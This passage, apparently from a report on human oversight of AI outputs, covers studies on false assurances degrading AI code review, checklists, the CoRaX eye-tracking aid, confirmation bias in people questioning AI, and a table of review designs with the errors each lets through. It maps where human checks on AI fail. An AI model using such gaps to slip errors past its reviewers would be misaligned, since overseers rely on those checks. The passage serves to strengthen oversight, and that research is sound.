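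False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models often searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. The effect of false assurances resembles the results from mammography, where radiologists missed many more cancers when the AI hadn't marked them.

Telling the models to treat the assurances as unproven claims seemed to help at first, but the gain disappeared when Liu and Gao repeated the test on new data. Checking each claim against the code in a separate step and then showing the model which claims had failed worked better. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. Another model's gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

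A small preliminary test gives a reason to be cautious about checklists. On 30 pairs of flawed and repaired functions, one model judged ten pairs correctly without notes, but only five or six when given the analyser's facts as a checklist. Working through the list made it more likely to call code safe. A human reviewer who ticks off many normal findings might do the same.

AI can also check the reviewer's attention. RSNA's *Collaborative AI Targets Perceptual Misses in Chest Radiography* describes CoRaX, a system that compares a radiologist's report and eye movements with the X-ray and points out areas that may need another look. It corrected about 21% of simulated misses in one test and 35% in another, but its developers have not tested it in clinical work yet. CoRaX detects findings that a radiologist missed, not mistakes in an AI's draft. A similar system could warn a reviewer who approved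 "bones intact" without looking at the ribs, but it would be less help to one who had looked at a rib fracture and dismissed it.

### People who use AI to check AI

Asking an AI to help check its own answer can make a person more confident in a mistake. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of an invented language. Participants answered alone, questioned an AI model about each problem and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its first answer was right for three of every four questions.

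Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after the conversations, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting the model's first answer. When that answer was wrong, which happened 192 times, they got the question right only 72 times (38%). In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In most of the other 52, the participant reached the correct answer through careful questioning, by drawing out contradictions or piecing the answer together from several replies.

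Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall. Interfaces that force people to think have a similar trade-off.

In a second study, people became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues tested older models on text questions, and the participants weren't experts. Still, the result is a problem for any design that only gets people to check more. Someone who begins with the AI's answer may look for evidence that supports it, and there is usually plenty when the answer sounds right.

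The table shows which step of review each design is most likely to strengthen: checking (*s*), seeing the mismatch (*d*) or acting on it (*o*).

| Design | Step it strengthens | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit of approved outputs | None directly, but it measures the result of all three | Errors that the auditor also misses, and errors in rare groups |
| Planted errors | Measures all three, and may raise *d* for the kinds planted | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
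| Sending people the answers that don't depend on the image | *s* | Answers that used the image but misread it |
| A specific question before the AI's answer appears | *s* and *d* | Anything the question doesn't cover |
| Blocking approval until someone resolves a disagreement | *o* | Errors on which the reviewer and the AI agree |
| A pointer to the evidence for each claim | *s* and *d* | Findings that the draft omits |
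| A list of what the model looked for and didn't find | *d*, for omissions | Stock phrases that the model wrote without using the image |
| A second AI model that sees the evidence but not the first answer | *d* | Errors that come from a shared prior |
| Eye tracking that prompts another look | *s* | Abnormalities that the reviewer saw and dismissed |
| Arguments for both possible answers | *d* and *o* | Errors that both arguments leave unmentioned |
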